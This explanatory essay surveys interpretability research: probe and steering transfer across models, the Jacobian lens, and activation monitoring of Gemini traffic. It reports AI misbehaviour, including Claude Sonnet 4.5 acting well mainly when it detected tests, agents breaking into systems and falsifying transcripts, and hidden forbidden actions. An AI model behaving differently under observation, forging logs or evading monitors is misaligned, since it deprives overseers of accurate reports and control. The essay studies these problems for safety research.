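Researchers can now look inside much larger models than they could in 2023. That year, Anthropic developed its sparse autoencoder work on a toy model with one layer and 512 neurons. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of weights. Goodfire has since extracted features from a model with a trillion weights.

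Many researchers still choose much smaller models, often for good reasons. Zhong and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model from 2024 that is about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. They chose it because they could run experiments quickly and because it worked with existing interpretability tools. Those tools include Gemma Scope, a ready-made collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, and another tool that traces circuits. A team that picks a newer model may have to build both before it can start on its research question.

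Speed mattered because of the design of the experiment. Zhong and colleagues needed many models with known rules, so they trained 20 for each combination of rule complexity, type of explanation and scenario. Each of the 720 models learned from 100,000 examples. Repeating that on a trillion-weight model would cost vastly more, and it wouldn't obviously answer the question better. (Whether the answer would be the same is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

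Tools and earlier findings also draw more researchers to a model that is already popular in research. Once several teams have published results on Gemma 2, a new team can compare its results with theirs only by using the same model. Sharing a model lets researchers check one another's work, but it can also keep a field working on that model long after most people have stopped using it. Traffic on Vercel's gateway moves to new models within months, while Gemma-2-2B was about two years old when *Pando* appeared.

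Some people in AI safety have gone further and argued that publishing very large models does little for outside safety research. After DeepSeek released the weights of V3 and R1, they argued that safety researchers had barely used either one and had instead chosen models that were easier to run, such as an 8-billion-weight model trained on R1's answers, or Qwen's QwQ-32B.

The claim is too strong if it means that nobody studies the big models. Goodfire published sparse autoencoders for the full 671-billion-weight R1 in April 2025, in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, and later worked on Kimi K2 Thinking. But both projects came from the same well-funded company, and its account of the Kimi work is mostly about engineering and reports no finding about safety. *Pando*, a university project, fits the claim well. Three projects can't show how common either choice is, but they suggest that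 in practice, mainly groups with their own engineers or people who can use a hosting service can study large open-weight models.

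## Do findings from open-weight models hold for closed ones?

Most researchers who study Gemma-2-2B or a small Qwen model hope to learn something that holds for other models too. Whether it does depends partly on whether they try to carry over a method, a trained tool or a finding. A method is a procedure, such as the steps for training a probe. A trained tool is what that procedure produces for one model, such as the list of numbers w in a particular probe. A finding is a claim about how a model works, for example that a single direction controls its refusals.

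Researchers can apply a method to any model whose activations they can see. A trained tool also has to fit those activations, which differ in length and arrangement between models. Anyone can state a finding about a closed model without access to it, but somebody has to check that the finding is true of that model, and outsiders usually can't. People who study an open-weight model to learn about Claude or ChatGPT therefore rely mostly on findings, which are harder to verify than methods or tools.

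### Same answer, different reasons

The most direct test comes from Meta. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on four benchmarks in which a model picks from a few fixed answers: BoolQ, WinoGrande, ANLI and RACE. The most detailed results come from BoolQ, which has 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a short passage.

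They could not see the closed models' activations, so they needed a number that they could get from word probabilities alone. They chose the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". For a model that gives "yes" 88% and "no" 12%, this is

ln 0.88 − ln 0.12 = −0.13 + 2.12 = 1.99.

A positive number means the model favours "yes", and a larger number means it is more confident.

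The log-odds also reveal something about the hidden activations. A model scores each possible word by taking the dot product of its final activation z with a vector u for that word. To turn the scores into log-probabilities, it subtracts a constant C that depends on the entire vocabulary. Outsiders can't calculate C, but it cancels in the subtraction:

log P(yes) − log P(no) = (z · u_yes − C) − (z · u_no − C) = z · (u_yes − u_no).

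The log-odds therefore measure how strongly the activation points along one direction, even though nobody outside the company has seen the activation.

Chlenski and colleagues then removed one sentence at a time from each prompt and recorded how the log-odds changed. A large change means the model relied on that sentence.

In an invented example, two models read a short passage about a bridge and answer the question "Can cyclists use it?" Both start with log-odds of 2.0.

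| Sentence removed | Model A's log-odds | Model B's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "The council added a cycle lane in 2019." | −0.3 | 1.9 |
| "A sign at the entrance shows a bicycle." | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| "The bridge is 400 metres long." | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both models answer "yes" with the same confidence. Removing the sentence about the cycle lane changes model A's answer to "no" but barely affects model B, which relies on the sign instead. A researcher who studied model A's internals to explain model B's answer would get the reason wrong, and comparing the two models' original answers would not reveal the mistake.

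#### What the comparison found

Chlenski and colleagues measured fidelity as a squared correlation, which is 1 if one model's numbers predict the other's perfectly along a straight line and 0 if they don't help at all. On BoolQ, the median fidelity between open and closed models was 0.669 for the answers but 0.404 for the effects of removing a sentence. For those effects, individual pairs ranged from 0.031 to 0.555. For comparison, shuffled data gave 0.175, and repeated measurements gave at least 0.913.

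Those medians may include results that aren't open-to-closed. Of the eleven models, only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite have unpublished weights. But the "closed" group has six models in at least part of the analysis, so it must include the three large Llama models.

Even the agreement on answers is weaker than it looks. Chlenski and colleagues found that Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o agreed at 0.66 across all questions, but at only 0.42 on questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 on those whose correct answer was "false". Both models usually answer correctly, so their log-odds form two clumps on a graph, one for each answer, and a line through both clumps fits well. Within each clump, the two models' levels of confidence match much less closely.

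The same thing happens across all the models. These are the median agreements over every pair:

| BoolQ questions | Answers | Effects of removing a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models answer correctly, they agree more about which sentences mattered than about how confident to be, so it is too simple to conclude that models agree on answers but not on reasons. This is encouraging for the use of surrogates, but safety researchers usually want to explain a model's failures, and the surrogate may not fail on the same questions.

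Chlenski and colleagues could also compare internal measurements for the five open models they ran themselves. Attention patterns, which show how much a model draws on each part of the text, were similar across models (median agreement 0.904). But one model's attention barely predicted which sentences mattered to another model's answer (median 0.005). The models also agreed on how much removing a sentence changed the final activation (0.843), but much less on whether the change pointed towards "yes" or "no" (0.201). Similar attention patterns are therefore poor evidence that two models work alike. Removing sentences is a better test, and it requires only black-box access.

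A surrogate can still be useful for some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence had most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for counting shared words. On the other prompts, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its own answer did not predict when its explanations would hold for GPT-4o.

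These tests cover fixed-choice questions, while people mostly use models for open-ended writing, conversation and agent work. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Claude and GPT-5 are missing because their interfaces don't provide the necessary probabilities, so the study can't show how well any surrogate explains them. Removing a sentence shows which evidence a model uses but not the circuit that processes it, and two models could rely on the same sentence but process it quite differently.

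### What counts as the same mechanism?

Researchers often claim that two models share a circuit without saying what "share" means. Trott (2025) separates five possible meanings in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. The examples concern attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

| Correspondence | What the two models would have in common |
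|---|---|
| Functional | Heads that do the same job |
| Developmental | Heads that appear at a similar point in training, such as after two billion tokens |
| Positional | Heads at a similar depth, such as halfway through the layers |
| Relational | Heads that connect to other components in the same way |
| Configurational | Heads that occupy the same region of the space of possible weights, or form the same geometric pattern |

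A broad finding, such as "models have heads that copy earlier text", carries over from one model to another as long as both have components that do the same job. Reusing a probe unchanged requires a closer match. A probe reads one direction at one layer, so both models must represent the same information in that direction at that layer.

Trott tested this on attention heads that focus on the previous token, using four sizes of Pythia, a family of small research models. Each size came in nine versions that started training from different random weights. In all four sizes, the heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. Larger models developed them somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied much more than their timing, even though the models trained on the same data.

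Trott deliberately chose an easy case, since a theory of transfer should work at least for near-identical models. The largest model had 410 million weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost 7,000 times as many. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, which doesn't establish what they do.

Induction heads are the best candidate for a mechanism that most language models share. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, where they sit at similar relative depths and develop similarly during training. Trott points out that what they do is closely tied to predicting the next token, which is what these models are trained to do.

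Mechanisms that matter for safety may be less widely shared across models. Developers add refusals and much of a chatbot's character in later training, which each company does differently. A 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues found that how a model computes a refusal depends on the training method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism. A finding about refusals in Qwen is therefore less likely to hold for Claude than a finding about induction heads.

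### Moving tools between model families

Researchers can't simply copy a probe from Llama to Qwen, because the seventeenth number in one model's activations has no particular connection to the seventeenth in the other's. They can try to translate between the models, however. They run both models on the same ordinary texts and fit a linear map M and an offset b so that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b,

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same text. To steer model B, they multiply model A's steering direction by M. To use model A's probe on model B, they translate in the opposite direction, from B's activations into A's, and apply the probe there.

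In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved both kinds of tool between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts and tested probes for truthfulness and sentiment. The translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, which is 0.47 above chance, a translated probe that keeps 85% of that margin has an AUROC of about 0.90.

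Steering directions did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. They kept between 44% and 93% of the effect of the target's own direction. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, so this is only a tendency among three models. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral ones.

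Even within one model, the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that best steers the model. For truthfulness, the best direction for detection changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. A good probe transferred to a new model may therefore not be able to control it.

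In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) studied directions that make a model more likely to produce a particular word. They tested whether a rotation, which turns a space without stretching it, could map these directions from one model family to another. They fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, across 56 pairings of 17 language models.

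Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". In the middle layers, such side effects of the rotated directions correlated at 0.78 with those of the target model's own directions. The best linear map, which can stretch the space as well as rotate it, reached 0.85. Murphy and Brostow's headline figure of 92% compares the rotation with that map, not with the target's own directions.

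Some of these directions also worked on images. Murphy and Brostow took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a text-only Llama model and added it to a Qwen vision-language model's internal representation of one half of a picture of two dogs. In 92% of such tests, the Qwen model named the new object only in that half. Directions transferred much more weakly between language models and image classifiers trained without text, with 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions.

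These experiments suggest that different models arrange common concepts in similar shapes. This may be compatible with the BoolQ results, where models disagreed about which sentences mattered, because models could share concepts and still combine them differently when they answer a question. Murphy and Brostow tested single words and averaged over many contexts, while Chlenski and colleagues looked at what drove particular answers. "Elephant" is also a much simpler concept than "deceiving the user", so evidence that the first transfers between models doesn't show that the second does.

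Findings transfer unreliably even between different-sized models in the same family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred steering directions that change the language of a reply from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. The directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports more consistent results for Llama 3, where directions from the 1B and 3B models mostly had similar effects on the 8B model. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, also proposed using small models to find steering directions for larger ones. For models that use software tools, *PRISM* (2026) fits the map between models on benign inputs only.

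#### Why this helps outsiders less than it seems

All these translations require access to both models' internals. To fit the map, researchers need the target model's activations, or at least its output weights, and outsiders can't get either from Claude. The experiments show that Anthropic could probably adapt some probes from an open-weight model, but not that anyone else could.

Anthropic might not need the translation either. If outside researchers publish their labelled examples and training recipe, the company can train a new probe directly on Claude, which should work at least as well as a translated one. Translation saves work mainly when labelled examples are scarce or private. For closed models, the method and the examples are therefore usually more useful to carry over than the trained tool.

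### From a base model to its descendants

Findings transfer better between models that share a base model. A developer usually trains a base model first and then turns it into a chatbot or a reasoning model, which other companies fine-tune. If a probe still works after those changes, one study can apply to many deployed variants.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, then applied it unchanged to two successors of that model. The successors were the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, using 800,000 samples produced with the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

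The further training rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the old probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources. In the distilled models, the rotation alone should have left the old probes with 82% to 86% of the separation available in the new model, but they kept 88% to 98%. A large change in a model's internals therefore doesn't prove that an old probe has stopped working.

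The probes' faults transferred too. On the second set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful. They beat a text-only classifier on that set by as little as 0.03 in one family and as much as 0.20 in another, so part of what they detected was alarming language. An auditor who reuses such a probe still has to check whether the original was good enough.

Sparse autoencoders have a more mixed record in the earlier work that Tsatsos reviews. Kissane and colleagues trained one on the base version of Mistral-7B and used it on the chat version. When they replaced the chat model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 98.85% of its performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% with an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. The same approach reconstructed activations poorly for Gemma v1 2B.

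Galichin and colleagues later tested Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Autoencoders trained on the base models reconstructed the chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse. The features remained relevant but activated in different patterns, so a label that was accurate for the base model may mislead in the chat model.

Whether a finding transfers between models seems to depend heavily on whether they share a base model. MacDiarmid and colleagues built simple detectors for models with a planted trigger, such as a coding model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. The detectors generalised well between models with different hidden goals when those models came from the same base model, but not when the base models differed.

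Repairs, like detectors, can transfer between related models. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) extracted a safety direction from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and packaged it as a small change to the weights. They applied this patch to eight related models published by other people, some of whom had deliberately weakened the safety training. These models scored on average 4.9 points lower than the original on refusing harmful requests, and the patch raised their scores by 8.5 points. It had little effect on their general ability or on how often they refused harmless requests.

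With a similar patch for Qwen models, gains in safety more often reduced general ability or caused needless refusals. Most of the tests used models with only one or two billion weights, and the patch helps only operators who want to use it.

Researchers who study a popular open-weight model can therefore expect many of their tools to work on its variants, though they still need to test each one. Testing a probe takes much less work than rebuilding it. But these results cover only models trained from the same base. When DeepSeek or Alibaba releases a new generation, outsiders may not know whether the company continued training the old weights or started from scratch, so a probe that still worked after fine-tuning could fail on the next release.

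### From Claude to open models: the Jacobian lens

What researchers learn from closed models can also apply to open ones. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduce the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading what a model represents internally but hasn't written. They developed it on Claude.

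Suppose a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". It will probably retrieve "basketball" while it processes "Jordan", before it has any reason to write the word. The Jacobian lens aims to make such intermediate concepts visible. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a layer and calculate how a tiny change in its activation would alter the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
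2. Average the Jacobians over many positions and about a thousand prompts. The average, J, captures what an activation generally disposes the model to say, not what it happens to say in one sentence.
3. Multiply the activation h by J, which converts it into the form that the final layer uses.
4. Apply the model's normal output step to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and list the highest.

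An invented example with two numbers shows what J adds. Let the activation at "Jordan" be h = (2, 1), and let J have the rows (0.5, 0) and (0.2, 1). Then

J h = (0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1, 0.2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = (1.0, 1.4).

If the output vector for "basketball" is (0, 2) and the one for "violin" is (2, 0), the scores are 2.8 and 2.0, so "basketball" comes first. (The real procedure also rescales the activation.) An older technique, the logit lens, skips J and applies the output step directly to h. It would score "basketball" 2 and "violin" 4, putting the wrong word first.

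On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed concepts that were in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the model read code with a bug or search results containing hidden instructions, the lens displayed words suggesting that the model had detected the problem. During some safety tests it displayed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had detected the test, although its replies did not mention it. However, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

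#### The method moved more easily than the findings

Anthropic gave an outside researcher an advance draft of its global workspace paper and asked for a public review. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes how the reviewer and two colleagues rebuilt the paper's lens for Qwen3.6-27B using only 25 prompts of 128 tokens each. A coding agent rebuilt it fairly well from the paper alone. They also tried it on a 397-billion-weight Qwen model, which took about an hour on eight H200 processors.

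The findings only partly carried over. The reviewer considers the core claims replicated, including the results on multilingual text and misspelled words. Swapping a concept inside Qwen only weakly changed what it reported, and the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed.

On questions that need two facts, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping the intermediate fact (here, France) changed Qwen's answer. But swapping the answer itself always worked better, so the test didn't show that Qwen used the intermediate fact as a separate step. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy.

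Those failures could come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model. Either way, they show why researchers need to check separately whether a method works on another model and whether a finding holds there. The lens worked on Qwen almost at once, but that didn't mean Qwen did everything Anthropic had seen Claude do.

The replication also produced a new hypothesis about closed models. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and the lens showed phrases such as "what does it mean" when Qwen read ambiguous sentences. Pushing the model away from those phrases made it worse at recognising puns and poems. The reviewer suspects that English-language models do something similar but have no single token for the lens to display. Only Anthropic could test this on Claude.

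Researchers have since improved the lens and released it for more open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* in October. Some positions in a text give very noisy Jacobians, which distort the average. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. They published the code, the finished lenses and an online demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, another collection, includes lenses for several Qwen models and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most-used model on Vercel's gateway in July.

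A closed laboratory can help people who study open models by publishing its methods. Anthropic did this without releasing Claude's weights. But replicating its findings on Qwen tests only whether they hold for Qwen.

### What a failed search shows

If researchers look for a deception mechanism in Qwen and find nothing, similar models, perhaps including closed ones, may still have one. Barez and colleagues give a closely related warning about the simplified stand-ins, such as sparse autoencoders, that researchers build to study a model. The original model may compute the same output differently, so it may contain a mechanism that is missing from the stand-in.

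The warning applies more strongly to a surrogate from another company. An autoencoder at least learns from the target's own activations, while Qwen and Claude were trained differently, and one may have abilities the other lacks. The poetry test that failed on Qwen may be an example. Gurnee and colleagues had found that changing a concept inside Claude could change how it completed a line of verse. A team that had studied only Qwen and got the same result might have concluded that language models don't plan rhymes this way.

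A failed search is still weak evidence, and a rough calculation shows how weak. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a closed model has some dangerous mechanism. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the surrogate has it too, and researchers who study a model that has it will find it half the time. They would then find it in the surrogate with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and miss it with a probability of 0.7. If we assume that the surrogate never has the mechanism unless the closed model does, and that there are no false alarms, the chance that the closed model has it after a failed search is

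(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.35 / 0.85 ≈ 41%.

The search has lowered the estimate from 50% to 41%. An equally good search of the closed model itself would have lowered it to 33%. (All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the 60% for any safety-relevant mechanism.)

Finding a mechanism in a surrogate is more useful than failing to find one, because it shows that training can produce such a mechanism and gives the closed model's developer something specific to look for. When a search fails, Barez and colleagues recommend stating exactly what was examined. For example, researchers would report that "no deception circuit was found" within the most influential tenth of a model's components and connections, rather than that "no deception circuit exists". If they studied a surrogate, they should also name it.

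## Who can act on what is found inside a model?

Usually only the developer of a closed model can retrain it, monitor its use or delay its release. Thousands of people can act on a finding about an open-weight model, but none of them can retrain or monitor every copy.

### A suspiciously good test result

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on the model. Many of these are honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to do something harmful, such as blackmail someone. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time. But it was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests, so it might have behaved well only when it thought it was being tested.

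Apollo Research, which tested the model from outside, had the same worry. It could not rule out that the low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic could investigate further because its staff could read and change the model's activations.

The researchers first looked at how the model's internal features had changed during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger. The same features were active when the model read a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail.

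The researchers then suppressed these signals and repeated the tests. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a very simple way of doing this. Record the activations for a prompt such as "you're in a test" and for one such as "you are talking to a real user", and take the difference:

v = h_test − h_real.

The method replaces each activation h with h − αv during the honeypot, where α sets the strength. If h_test is (1, 3) and h_real is (1, 1), then v = h_test − h_real = (0, 2). At a strength of 1, the activation (2, 2.5) becomes (2, 0.5). The first number stays the same because it doesn't differ between the two prompts.

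Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that with the signals suppressed, the model mentioned tests much less often in honeypots and longer multi-turn audits, and in some cases misbehaved more. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Nanda's team, puts the rate of misbehaviour after suppression at roughly 8%.

The 8% comes from honeypots, which are much more tempting than ordinary work, so it does not mean that Sonnet 4.5 mistreats one customer in twelve. The figure may also be too low, because some evaluation awareness probably remained. In experiments on another model, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that adding or subtracting directions changed evaluation awareness less than stating in the prompt whether the scenario was a test. Or the figure may be too high, because a strong push on the activations can disturb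 a model in unrelated ways. The rise from 0% matters more than the exact rate, because it is good evidence that the original result was misleading.

This finding corrected a measurement but did not make the model behave better, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 as its "most aligned" model by its own metrics. The problem has persisted. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

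### From a finding to a repair

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a repair. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder, a tool described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve much of what was in the activation. But training doesn't require the description to be true, so the researchers checked important results with other methods.

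Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the tool helped researchers trace this to malformed examples in the fine-tuning data. A developer can correct such examples before the next training run. Someone with only the weights might have found the same clue but could not have looked up the examples.

The audit also looked for cases where the model was aware of being tested but didn't say so. The tool detected awareness in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven the model had never mentioned a test. Taken alone, this is weak evidence, because the tool also reported awareness in 4% of ordinary conversations. The readings also changed as predicted when researchers made the scenarios more realistic or steered the model's awareness up or down, which is more persuasive.

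The incidents in which agents broke into outside systems were a harder case. Anthropic assessed its own incidents and could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time, which it suspects was due to newer training environments. It also added tests for the problem, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by breaking the rules. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. So the company could act without a full explanation, but it is less certain that the fix will last.

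OpenAI's investigators seem to have had even less evidence. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in METR's 91-page report on the break-in at Hugging Face, or in OpenAI's own report. The evidence consisted mainly of about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out having missed better forgeries.

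Henry takes this as a reason to read activations, which an agent can't edit as easily as a log. That is reasonable, but OpenAI's account also supports a simpler remedy. The company says its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on the long-term goal of breaking models into understandable parts and working out how those parts produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team now gives much more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

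Developers may soon learn less from what their models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning only in activations, someone will have to read the activations to monitor it.

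The other main reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate, including attacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigating them often requires knowing what the model represented when it acted, or which details of the situation led to its decision.

The team's current work has three parts:

- **Monitoring:** The team is trying to detect misalignment that a model does not express in words. Lindsey does not consider these methods reliable enough to be the main defence, but they can catch things that other monitors miss.
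- **Root causes:** When a model misbehaves, researchers change the context, sample many new replies, examine the activations and look for the components responsible. AI agents have made some early progress with the last step.
- **Basic science:** The team still studies how models represent the world and how training generalises. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

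A developer can do only a limited amount with a finding. If researchers discover a fault and the company trains the model against it, the model may improve only in situations that resemble the training examples.

Lindsey's team is not a neutral judge of whether its own work has become urgent. But Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, partly for reasons that reflected poorly on its own past work. Nanda said that the elaborate attempts to reverse-engineer whole models had contributed nothing to the Sonnet 4.5 result, which came from subtracting one set of activations from another. After spending most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, his team concluded that these are good for suggesting unexpected explanations, but that probes and simple steering work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

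Nanda also gives a reason to investigate even when the misbehaviour is obvious. If a model puts a serious security flaw into its company's monitoring code, it may have been confused or trying to disable the monitor. He expects that nobody will respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. Otherwise, the people in charge could dismiss the evidence and leave the model as it is, even if they have the power to retrain it.

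### Probes that watch live traffic

A developer can also leave the model as it is and monitor how people use it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Having another language model read every request could double the cost of the service. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations the model has already computed.

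Their simplest probe scored each token of a request and averaged the scores. It caught most short attacks but missed 99% of those in very long prompts. An invented example shows why. Suppose a harmful request of 1,000 tokens, each scoring 5, sits in the middle of 899,000 tokens of harmless code, each scoring −1. The average is

(1,000 × 5 − 899,000 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.99,

so the prompt as a whole looks harmless. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and reports the highest. In the example that is 5, however much code surrounds the request. This probe missed only 3% of long attacks, although it had trained only on short prompts. Training a different probe directly on long prompts gave a slightly lower overall error but cost 22 times as much.

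They compared the probe with two Gemini models that read each request and judged it.

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary short prompt | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Misses a short attack | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Misses an attack in a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Misses an attack spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
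| Misses an attack disguised by another AI model | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| Weighted error overall | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

The overall figures look much better than some of the individual ones because the weighting treats a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. There is a good reason for this. If 100 of every million requests are attacks, a probe with these error rates for short prompts would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Only one alarm in 78 would be real. (The number of attacks is invented, but any realistic number would be small.)

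The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the judges. In the best arrangement, the probe handled the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the uncertain 8%. This combination had a lower error than either one alone and cost about a fiftieth as much as sending everything to Flash. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking could change.

Google has since deployed probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini. This is the clearest example so far of interpretability research protecting a closed model in daily use. However, Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do little to stop attackers who keep adapting their prompts. The error rates also come from test prompts, so the deployed probes may do better or worse on real attacks.

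### Who can act once the weights are public

The developer of an open-weight model has the same powers as the developer of a closed one until it publishes the weights. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. After publication, a developer can improve the next version, but it cannot recall the copies people already have, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.

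The companies that host open-weight models have the most power at that point. A company that runs DeepSeek or Kimi on its own servers computes the activations for every customer's requests, so it could run a probe like Google's. Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking showed that modified serving software can collect activations quickly. A gateway that only forwards requests to other companies doesn't have the activations, but it could stop using hosts that don't monitor for misuse.

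Computation should not be much of an obstacle. A simple probe on Qwen3.8-27B adds about one multiplication for every five million that the model already does. Google's better probes need more computation, but still very little compared with the model.

Preparing the probes takes more work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that enforces one fixed policy on one model, but does not establish whether it works on other deployed systems. A host that offers ten unrelated models might therefore need ten probes, and more if it also wants to detect help with biological weapons. It would need fewer for ten variants of the same Qwen model, since Tsatsos found that probes usually still work after fine-tuning.

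Hosts may also have little reason to monitor for misuse. They compete to offer the same weights at a low price, and customers can switch hosts almost immediately. Much of the demand for open-weight models has come from people who prefer looser content filters. A host that blocks more requests than its rivals could lose those customers, along with some security professionals whose legitimate work looks like an attack. Google faces a milder version of this problem, because nobody else can offer Gemini without Google's monitoring.

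A business that builds a product on an open-weight model has a more direct interest in fixing it. If a bank's assistant invents account details or a coding tool inserts security flaws, the business loses customers and may face lawsuits. It can train a probe on its own copy, change the weights or switch models without the original developer's permission. A company that pays for access to Claude can add filters around the model, but it can't inspect or alter its internals.

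### What research can improve in an open-weight model

Other people can apply Han and Takahashi's safety patch for small Llama models without retraining the models, but those who weaken safety training on purpose are the least likely to install it.

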